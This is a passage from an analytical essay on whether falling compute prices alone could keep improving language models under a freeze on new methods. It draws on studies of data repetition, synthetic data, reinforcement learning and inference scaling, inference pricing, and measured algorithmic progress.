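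All of these experiments are tiny by frontier standards. Kim and colleagues saw similar gains when they repeated theirs with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but 15 trillion is over 9,000 times more. Time may also be an obstacle. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that the best possible result can require a prohibitive number of sequential training steps. Buying more chips only partly solves this problem.

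### Turning compute into text

Developers can also use a trained model to write new training text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, distinguishes two approaches. A large model can write textbooks or stories from scratch, or a smaller model can rephrase existing web pages, for example as clear encyclopaedia articles or questions and answers. By 2025 rephrasing had become the dominant approach, and the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had reported using it or benefiting from it.

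Rephrasing existing text with a language model takes little compute compared with training on the result. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token, while training a 400-billion-parameter model on that token takes 2.4 × 10¹², or 150 times as much. Using a larger model to rephrase doesn't seem to help much. DatologyAI saw only marginal gains when it moved from a 3-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one. The price of compute therefore doesn't limit this kind of text, and cheaper compute would do little to improve it.

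In the largest controlled comparison of synthetic and web text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. The speedup probably overstates what a frontier developer would gain, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered and rephrasing also cleans it up.

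Repeatedly rephrasing the same documents brings diminishing returns. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) generated up to 32 versions of each document in a set of 200 million tokens. The gain levelled off at the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much real data. Joining the versions of each document into one long document raised this to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80. Llama 3.1 8B, which generated the text, was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from that earlier training. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain all of it, but a frontier developer has no model trained on more text than its own to use in this way.

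Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. A model can attempt a mathematics problem or write a program many times, and the developer keeps only the attempts that pass a test. The test adds information that the model didn't have, so the selected text can be better than what the model usually writes. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which was trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems. They were less sure that the approach would work for ordinary language, which often has no reliable test. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses such tests more directly.

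Synthetic data can make models worse unless it is checked or mixed with real text. If each model trains on the previous model's output, small errors accumulate and the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when the training data is entirely synthetic, but a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, describes work suggesting that keeping the real data only delays collapse, or that collapse occurs even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

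Kang and colleagues found no degradation from rephrased text, although mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed some of the patterns predicted by the theory of model collapse. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, while the theory is mostly about many rounds. For developers who keep their human-written text and add rephrased versions of it, sudden collapse seems less of a risk than gains levelling off.

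### What a freeze on methods would allow

Whether these techniques count as existing methods depends on when the freeze begins. The table assumes that it begins at the end of 2026.

| Technique | Under frozen methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating text a few times | Allowed | Known since at least 2023 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | Allowed | Old techniques, though developers would have to tune them again at frontier scale |
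| Saved versions that imitate each other, and hidden tokens | Allowed | Published in June 2026 but tested only on small models |
| Rephrasing web pages | Allowed | Already in use at several large developers |
| Generating checkable mathematics and code | Allowed | Already works where tests exist |
| Reliable checks for open-ended writing | Needs invention | No general test of quality exists |
| Replacing human text entirely | Needs invention | Known methods lead to collapse |

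Retuning is the hardest of these to classify. Baron and colleagues had to work out new rules for choosing the settings before extra compute reliably helped, and they tested those rules on runs that used at most 16 times as much compute as the runs they derived them from. Applying the same rules to a run thousands of times larger is allowed under a freeze, but if the rules failed at that scale, finding better ones would be new research.

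A freeze on algorithmic innovation starting at the end of 2024 would have excluded most of the progress described here. In 2023, the evidence suggested that further repeats of the training data were nearly worthless after a few dozen passes. By June 2026, Mandal and colleagues were still making small gains after hundreds of passes, but they needed new training methods to do so. More compute under the old methods would have made the models worse.

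## Spending cheaper compute on reasoning and reinforcement learning

Developers who run short of training text can still use compute for longer reasoning and for reinforcement learning (RL), where it allows more attempts at tasks that a program can score. Both remain possible without new methods, but steady improvement would still require exponentially growing compute, because the returns to each are roughly logarithmic, as they are for pre-training.

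### Paying once or at every use

RL is part of training, so a developer pays for it once per model. Reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model:

total cost = training cost + number of answers × cost per answer

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and gives 10 billion answers, each costing one cent to generate. Training it with ten times as much compute adds $900 million, or 9 cents per answer. If people use the model ten times as much, the extra training adds only 0.9 cents per answer. Making the model reason 30 times as long adds 29 cents per answer, however many people use it.

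Because reasoning adds to the cost of each answer, users can reserve long reasoning for the questions that need it. But a developer can't spread that cost over more customers, as it can with training, so spending on training makes more sense for a popular model.

### Returns to each kind of compute

OpenAI's two charts for o1 plot its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Ord compares their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute. Since the RL slope is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

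The inference result seems fairly common. Ord finds the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He adds that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

For RL, the best additional evidence is a chart from the launch of o3, the successor to o1. Across the two models, accuracy on AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Each tenfold increase therefore added an average of 15.5 points, close to the 15 points implied by the o1 chart. On a separate chart, o3, trained with roughly ten times as much RL compute, needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. This also fits the rule, under which a tenfold increase in RL compute should improve scores about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

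In Ord's last check, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, which he says would fit a further tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI hasn't published how much RL it used for GPT-5, so this check is weaker and can't confirm the rule.

The two kinds of compute also depend on each other. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, the non-reasoning model it was probably built from. Reasoning training made the model somewhat better at a fixed answer length, but most of the improvement came from enabling it to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A developer who pays for more RL therefore often has to pay for longer answers too.

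Both routes seem to need much more compute than pre-training for the same improvement. Ord cites two earlier studies which estimate that inference compute has to grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute, which is roughly one GPT generation. Doubling the number of factors of ten, from three to six, gives a million-fold increase for RL. The million-fold figure is very rough, partly because one of the two studies measured programs that play board games.

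### Why reinforcement learning was cheap at first

Developers could afford enormous increases in RL because they started with so little of it. If a model's RL compute is a fraction r of its pre-training compute, then

total training compute = pre-training compute × (1 + r)

Ord's example starts with RL using 1% as much compute as pre-training (r = 0.01). Ten times as much RL then raises total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. If that improves the model as much as tripling the length of every answer, it is an excellent use of compute. Once r reaches 1, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the one after that by about nine.

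A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had caught up with pre-training compute. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected that scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times would bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which gains would no longer be cheap. Another million-fold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips each.

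RL and reasoning therefore each started a new logarithmic curve like the old one. Early gains on such a curve cost little, since multiplying a small budget by ten still leaves a small budget. Progress sped up when developers reached these new curves. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If algorithmic innovation stopped, developers could keep moving along these curves, but they would not find new ones with inexpensive early gains.

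### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already solve, and that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. It disputes the strength of the RL evidence and how long high inference costs last.

Epoch AI points out that the o1 chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. Ord found a later version with relative numbers that confirm the factor of 100, but the absolute amounts are still missing. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and that RL methods have probably improved considerably since.

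The 10,000-fold estimate depends heavily on how much the methods have improved. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. If today's methods had twice the slope of o1's, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000 times. However, the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't establish the slope at the frontier. A freeze would fix the slope at whatever developers had reached by then.

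RL may also have a ceiling that more compute can't lift. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the returns with an S-shaped curve:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R_C is the model's success rate after RL with compute C, and R_0 is its success rate before RL. A is the ceiling on the success rate, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and 100 times C_mid gives 99%. The middle of the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so Ord's straight lines may be the middle of such a curve, as he suggests.

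The researchers compared training choices in runs of 3,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours to find those with the highest performance ceiling. They combined the best choices into ScaleRL and tested the fitted curve by extending training to as many as 100,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the method. If algorithmic innovation stopped, a developer could probably still raise the ceiling by starting from a better pre-trained model or adding tasks, but not by improving the method.

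Epoch AI's other objection is that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by roughly a factor of three. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

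This answers the worry that new abilities will stay expensive well enough, but it supports the optimistic argument about compute much less. Cheaper hardware is one of the causes Epoch AI lists, but most of them are better methods: smaller models that match larger ones, more concise reasoning, and more efficient token generation.

A freeze wouldn't stop all of these savings at once, because developers could still distil a new, larger model into a cheaper one. Epoch AI expects distillation to have limits too, because a model below some size probably can't have strong general abilities however it is trained, and heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle.

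### How much of the falling price comes from hardware

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated hardware from the other causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. This method counts the extra tokens that reasoning models produce, which comparing token prices alone would miss. They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell among models that offered a better score or a lower price than their predecessors.

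Prices fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They divided the price decline for these models by an estimate of hardware progress and attributed the remainder to better methods.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | Hardware | Better methods | Competition |
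|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 1.43× | 3.2× | 1.15× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 1.43× | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The three factors in each row multiply to give the total. The competition column is the ratio between the trend for all models and the trend for open-weight models. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall on GPQA Diamond and a seventh on AIME. Chips and rents also accounted for about a fifth of the fall in the cost of training a GPT-4-class model.

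Even these shares may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues get the 1.43 by treating hardware costs as falling 30% a year. But the source they cite reports that performance per dollar *rises* about 30% a year, which would make the hardware factor 1.3× and raise the contribution of methods to about 3.6×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the hardware figure as about 1.3× when it restates the result.

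The estimate for methods is much less certain, with a 90% interval on GPQA Diamond of 1.5× to 6.8×. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, rather than only those that improved on price or score, the contribution of methods on that benchmark disappeared. They think developers of the other models were often pursuing different goals, such as speed. Even if they are right, the 3× figure describes only the best models for the money.

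If methods stopped improving and profit margins stayed the same, the price of a given score would fall at about the hardware rate of 1.3× to 1.49× a year. A tenfold fall would then take six to nine years, compared with 11 to 17 months on the measured trends.

Later measurements of the total fall vary widely. In September 2026, Epoch AI put it at 13 times a year since 2023. In one example, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost per question at the same GPQA Diamond score fell from $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in less than 18 months. Part of this may reflect training aimed at the benchmarks. The decline slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score to 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. But even 32% a quarter is 4.7 times a year,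 far faster than hardware has improved.

### Prices across the whole market

Prices fall much more slowly when the estimate includes more than the cheapest model for each score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a measure of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. It estimated how price varied with ability in each month, then how much the price of the same ability changed over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for the same ability fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

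The prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. Almost all of the overall decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. The 7% figure hints at what might happen to prices in a freeze, because an existing model's price can fall without any new training method. Sellers evidently passed on little of the hardware improvement over those 18 months. But list prices can differ a good deal from costs, and many large customers get discounts that Zhu couldn't observe.

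Price per token can also mislead if newer models use more tokens. Zhu built an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Depending on the version, the index rose at a logarithmic rate of 0.31 or 0.79 a year, or fell at 0.48. The interval around each estimate includes zero, so the data don't establish whether a task of given quality became cheaper or more expensive. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this question.

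The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be cheapest for some level of performance, so it can't be used to test Epoch AI's figure of 13 times a year, and the two results don't contradict each other.

### Why the best models cost more to run

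Reaching a given benchmark score became cheaper, but running the best available model became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks on record-setting models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. For example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

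Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, GPQA Diamond scores among the models that were best for their price improved about half as fast. The difference was smaller on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised scores on those two benchmarks without making each answer much more expensive.

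A model can also cost more to run because it is doing a larger task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task. Thinking ten times as long about the same problem raises the cost per unit of work, but completing a task ten times as long may not. Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks of the length at which they succeed half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. If so, developers still have room to spend more per task before people become cheaper. But using that room requires larger budgets, and cheaper compute would add to it only gradually.

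### Points per year at a constant cost per answer

Suppose each doubling of reasoning length adds p points to a benchmark score, and compute per dollar grows by a factor g each year. If a developer keeps the cost of each answer constant, then

points gained per year = p × log₂(g)

A model that goes from 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference gains 60 points over 6.64 doublings, so p is about 9 points per doubling. Performance per dollar spent on chips grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, so g is 1.49 and log₂(g) is 0.575 doublings a year. At that rate, the model gains about 5.2 points a year and takes about 11.5 years to climb from 20% to 80%. At g = 1.3, it gains 3.4 points a year and takes nearly 18 years.

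A 49% gain in performance per dollar cuts the price of a given amount of compute by a third, not by 49%. If the price fell 49% a year, a dollar would buy 1.96 times as much compute each year and the model would gain 8.8 points.

Cheaper compute also lets the same budget buy more RL training. By Ord's rule, 1.49 times as much RL compute is worth about 1.22 times as much inference. If the RL budget also stays constant and the two gains can be added together, this contributes another 2.6 points a year. The total would be about 7.8 points a year, but only in the middle of the curve, before either RL or the benchmark approached a ceiling.

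AIME is a favourable case. Regressions by Gundlach and colleagues show roughly how scores on all three benchmarks vary with price, assuming they took the logarithm of price to base 10, the base that makes their results consistent with one another.

| Benchmark | Price increase needed to go from 20% to 80% | Points gained in a year from 50%, with compute 1.49× cheaper | Points gained in a year from 50% at constant price, from all causes |
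|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 70× | 6.5 | 40 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6,300× | 3.2 | 21 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73,000× | 2.5 | 16 |

The AIME figure is close to Ord's factor of 100, although it comes from different data. The other two are much worse, possibly because extra reasoning helps less on questions that depend on knowledge. These are correlations across models that differed in size and profit margin as well as reasoning length, and the SWE-bench figures come from only 13 data points. But on all three benchmarks, cheaper compute alone would deliver roughly an eighth to a sixth of the yearly gain that users got at a constant price.

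Because inference is a running cost, a rise in the price of compute affects it immediately. If spending per answer stayed the same, a 50% rise in rental prices, like the one in 2026, would shorten reasoning by a third and lower the score in the AIME example by about five points. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warned that a shortage was likely if demand kept growing, especially demand for agents that work through long tasks. It predicted that access to the best models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. It also predicted that efficiency gains would keep those users from losing any capability, but such gains would protect them much less if methods stopped improving.

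## How far new training methods depend on growing compute

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and some ideas help only in large training runs. Methods may therefore be unlikely to stop improving while compute keeps growing. How unlikely depends on how quickly methods have been improving and how much of that improvement came from new ideas.

### Measured rates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate covers 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered published results for 231 language models. They took the usual loss formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective values that grow over time:

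effective parameters = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective tokens = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a base year, and a and b are the rates of progress to be estimated. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 to 9 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

Between 2014 and 2023, that rate adds up to a gain of about 22,000×. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period. To estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to better algorithms.

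Most of the million-fold growth came from spending, so this is less encouraging for pure scaling than it sounds. At 1.3× to 1.49× a year, cheaper chips alone would have produced only 11- to 36-fold growth over those nine years.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher and vary widely. Epoch AI lists a 2025 study by Ho and others whose main method gives 6× a year and whose two alternative methods give 10× and 20×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each level of ability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and 60× a year on a weighted average of the lines. For the following year, MIRI expected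 about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

These rates measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models, and published methods and distillation can make that much faster than progress at the frontier. The line-drawing method is also unreliable when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that extrapolating from this pair would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) a year.

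These studies mostly treat progress as something that happens with time, a shared weakness that matters for a freeze. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, a new method helps small and large models by the same factor. The team warned that this might be false, and that nobody had directly observed a gain anywhere near 22,000×.

### Two old changes that pay more at larger scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to trace the sources of the 22,000× gain by experiment. The first experiments were ablations, which removed one modern component at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word position, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. No single change doubled the compute needed.

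The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a predicted 21.7× efficiency gain for a modern Transformer over an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixtures of experts brought the total at small scale to only about 76×.

The authors then looked for methods whose benefit grows with compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

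Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here 1.9 is the assumed floor for the loss. Suppose an LSTM trained with compute C reaches the same loss as a Transformer trained with C/f. Setting the two losses equal shows that f is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at one loss and 29× at a lower one. By contrast, a Transformer without its main post-2017 refinements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

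The other scale-dependent change corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens. The old advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew. Extrapolating both changes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the authors take as the compute frontier among notable models in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
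|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and tokens | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything that helps equally at all scales | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. That gain is about a seventh of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data, better tokenizers or untested methods might explain the difference.

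Very little of this was measured at a realistic size. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and by the usual rule its training took around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The headline figures come from extending the curves to runs about 65,000 times larger. Even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485× if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller than measured, and 35,860× if it were 25% larger. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

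The two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation tested, so that qualitative finding is more reliable than the 3,360× figure. But it can't explain all the progress in models. Epoch AI notes that models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more naturally than old methods becoming more effective at larger scales.

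### Why a frozen method stays on its own curve

If the finding is roughly right, some of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress required no new algorithms. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1× a year. On the fitted curves, that growth alone multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.5 each year. Researchers who measure progress against older models would count this gain as innovation.

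The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend entirely on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built the same way, with two older architectures. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, which is a growth rate of zero.

If algorithmic innovation stopped, more compute would improve models only as much as the scaling curves for existing methods already predict. Suppose a developer increases compute tenfold with no new methods. On the fitted Transformer curve, the reducible loss falls by 19%. Effective compute measured against LSTMs rises 19-fold, because the Transformer's advantage also grows by a factor of 1.9. That extra factor reflects how much worse an LSTM would have done, so it isn't algorithmic progress on top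 of the 19% fall in loss.

The Transformer's scaling exponent already includes its growing advantage, so adding that advantage to the growth in compute counts it twice. A forecast that assumes no new methods should apply only the growth in actual compute to the best current method's scaling curve.

One small exception is that developers could still switch between existing methods, some of which may work poorly at today's scale but well at a larger one. In the experiments for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, scale-dependent methods made very small models worse, then matched the baseline as the models grew. Cheaper compute could make a neglected method of this kind worth using, or make a current method obsolete. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work suggesting that filtering training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to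 filter.

### Byrnes's sceptical account and the replies

Steven Byrnes (2026) goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, arguing that ordinary improvements to the learning algorithm have been slow all along. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer, they have increased training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and treats the 8-month halving time as largely an artefact of comparing models of very different sizes.

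Byrnes also doubts Amodei's claim that training costs fall fourfold each year. Over the seven years that Amodei had mainly worked on Transformers, that would compound to about 16,000×, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40%, and then restores it through better engineering, an insider might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see more chips running at the same utilisation as before.

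This criticism seems partly right. Amodei's rate includes better chips, but removing their contribution of 1.3× to 1.5× a year still leaves a factor of 1,000 to 2,600 over seven years. However, Amodei was guessing the current rate, and his team's 2020 estimate was 1.68× a year, which gives only about 38× over the same period. Byrnes doubts that the rate has risen so much, though he says he has no experience training LLMs.

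Readers of his first version objected that he had left out many methods, including several in DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts. He partly agreed and raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10×. The omission came from his main source, which covers nothing after 2023 and didn't experiment with mixtures of experts, data or reasoning. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain from mixtures of experts at 7× and 20×, growing with scale, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumed a constant 2×.

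More importantly for the question of a freeze, Byrnes counts only one kind of progress as improvement to the learning algorithm. He puts better training data, longer context windows, reasoning and reinforcement learning in separate categories, though he agrees that they matter. He roughly divides the savings in nanochat into 8× from better data and 5× from the learning algorithm. New ways of making or selecting data count as innovation here, so a freeze would stop those gains too. Reasoning can also be expressed as an efficiency gain. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some benchmarks as older models with about ten times the training compute.

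His figure of 30% a year is therefore plausible as the pace of small refinements to the Transformer, but developers would lose considerably more than that if algorithmic innovation stopped.

### Whether cheaper compute leads to new methods

Falling prices also let researchers run more experiments. If compute per dollar grows 1.3× to 1.49× a year, a fixed research budget buys 14 to 54 times as many FLOP after ten years. If a shortage of experiments limits innovation, cheaper compute should let researchers keep developing new methods.

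*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and adds up the FLOP used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 28 hours to do the same computation, which would cost $56 at $2 an hour. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run.

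Barnett found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on the list. He concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, cheaper compute alone wouldn't speed it up much.

But the FLOP used per innovation in the catalogue rose about 2.5× a year, excluding innovations with negligible compute, well above Barnett's figure of 1.3× a year for performance per dollar. If new methods needed all of that compute, their cost would have nearly doubled every year despite falling prices. On this trend, the median innovation would use about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would cost roughly $1.4 million on H100s at the same rent. The trend is weak evidence of how much compute researchers needed, because they may have used more only because they had more.

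The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, work inside closed companies, post-training, and most later tests of whether a method still works in a large model. These omissions are serious if finding a method takes little compute and validating it takes a lot. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that raise capabilities most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

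The two largest changes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* differ in how much they depended on growing compute. The Transformer's inventors used about a hundredth of GPT-2's training compute. Finding a better balance between parameters and training tokens took Hoffmann and colleagues more than 400 training runs, and Chinchilla, the model that confirmed the result, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 150 times GPT-2's compute. Byrnes suggests that researchers were late to discover that the earlier balance was wrong both because the search required so much compute and because the mistake hardly mattered until training runs got very large.

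Counting innovations therefore understates how much compute matters, because minor refinements count as much as major corrections. A strict compute cap might have left half the methods on Barnett's list in place but still removed one of the two most important.

Forethought adds that larger runs make good methods easier to notice. If a method's advantage grows with compute, researchers can implement it badly and still see the advantage. Had nobody invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might have beaten an LSTM by 100×, compared with 1,000× for a good one. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works the same way, since training can only strengthen what worked if the model sometimes succeeds at the task, and small models rarely succeed.

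Forethought uses this argument against the AI 2040 proposal, which would grow the largest training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that anyone could prevent researchers from finding new methods while compute grew that much.

The argument is persuasive for a million-fold increase in compute, but falling prices provide far less. If performance per dollar rises sixfold to 30-fold in a decade, the advantage of a method that scales as well as the Transformer did against the LSTM would grow by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.6. On constant budgets, cheaper compute would make some new methods easier to find, but researchers could still miss them.

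### AI systems as a source of new methods

Developers can also use compute to run AI systems that research new training methods. If those systems become good enough, cheaper compute would let developers run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, which would make a halt in innovation much harder to imagine.

The usual model of AI improving AI, as Epoch AI explains it, uses a return to research, r, defined so that doubling all the research effort ever spent multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems doing research could improve AI fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, even with a fixed stock of compute. If r is below 1, each round of improvement gives a smaller boost than the one before, and the process dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

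Those estimates are based on training efficiency improving threefold a year. The essay's author, Anson Ho, now thinks the improvement is closer to tenfold, which would raise r. But the estimates also attribute all of that progress to researchers, and part of it may have come from training larger models. Correcting for this would lower r. Ho leans towards thinking that compute will be a serious bottleneck. He gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI systems have automated AI research.

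AI already appears to help with the engineering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later, which it treats as a sign of help from AI. However, merging more code into a software product is very different from finding a better training method. A team can write code four times as fast and still wait just as long for a large training run to show whether an idea works.

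The methods themselves show much less sign of a sustained acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested whether algorithmic progress had sped up after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic change, though their data end before AI could have helped much. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by an average of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. That average neither indicates nor rules out a recent acceleration, and progress on benchmarks reflects spending as well as methods.

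These findings bear on whether AI research will speed up, a much stronger claim than that it will continue. Even modest help from AI makes a complete halt less likely, because developers can use it to keep searching for small improvements after human researchers run out of promising ideas or move on to other work.

### A full stop and a slowdown

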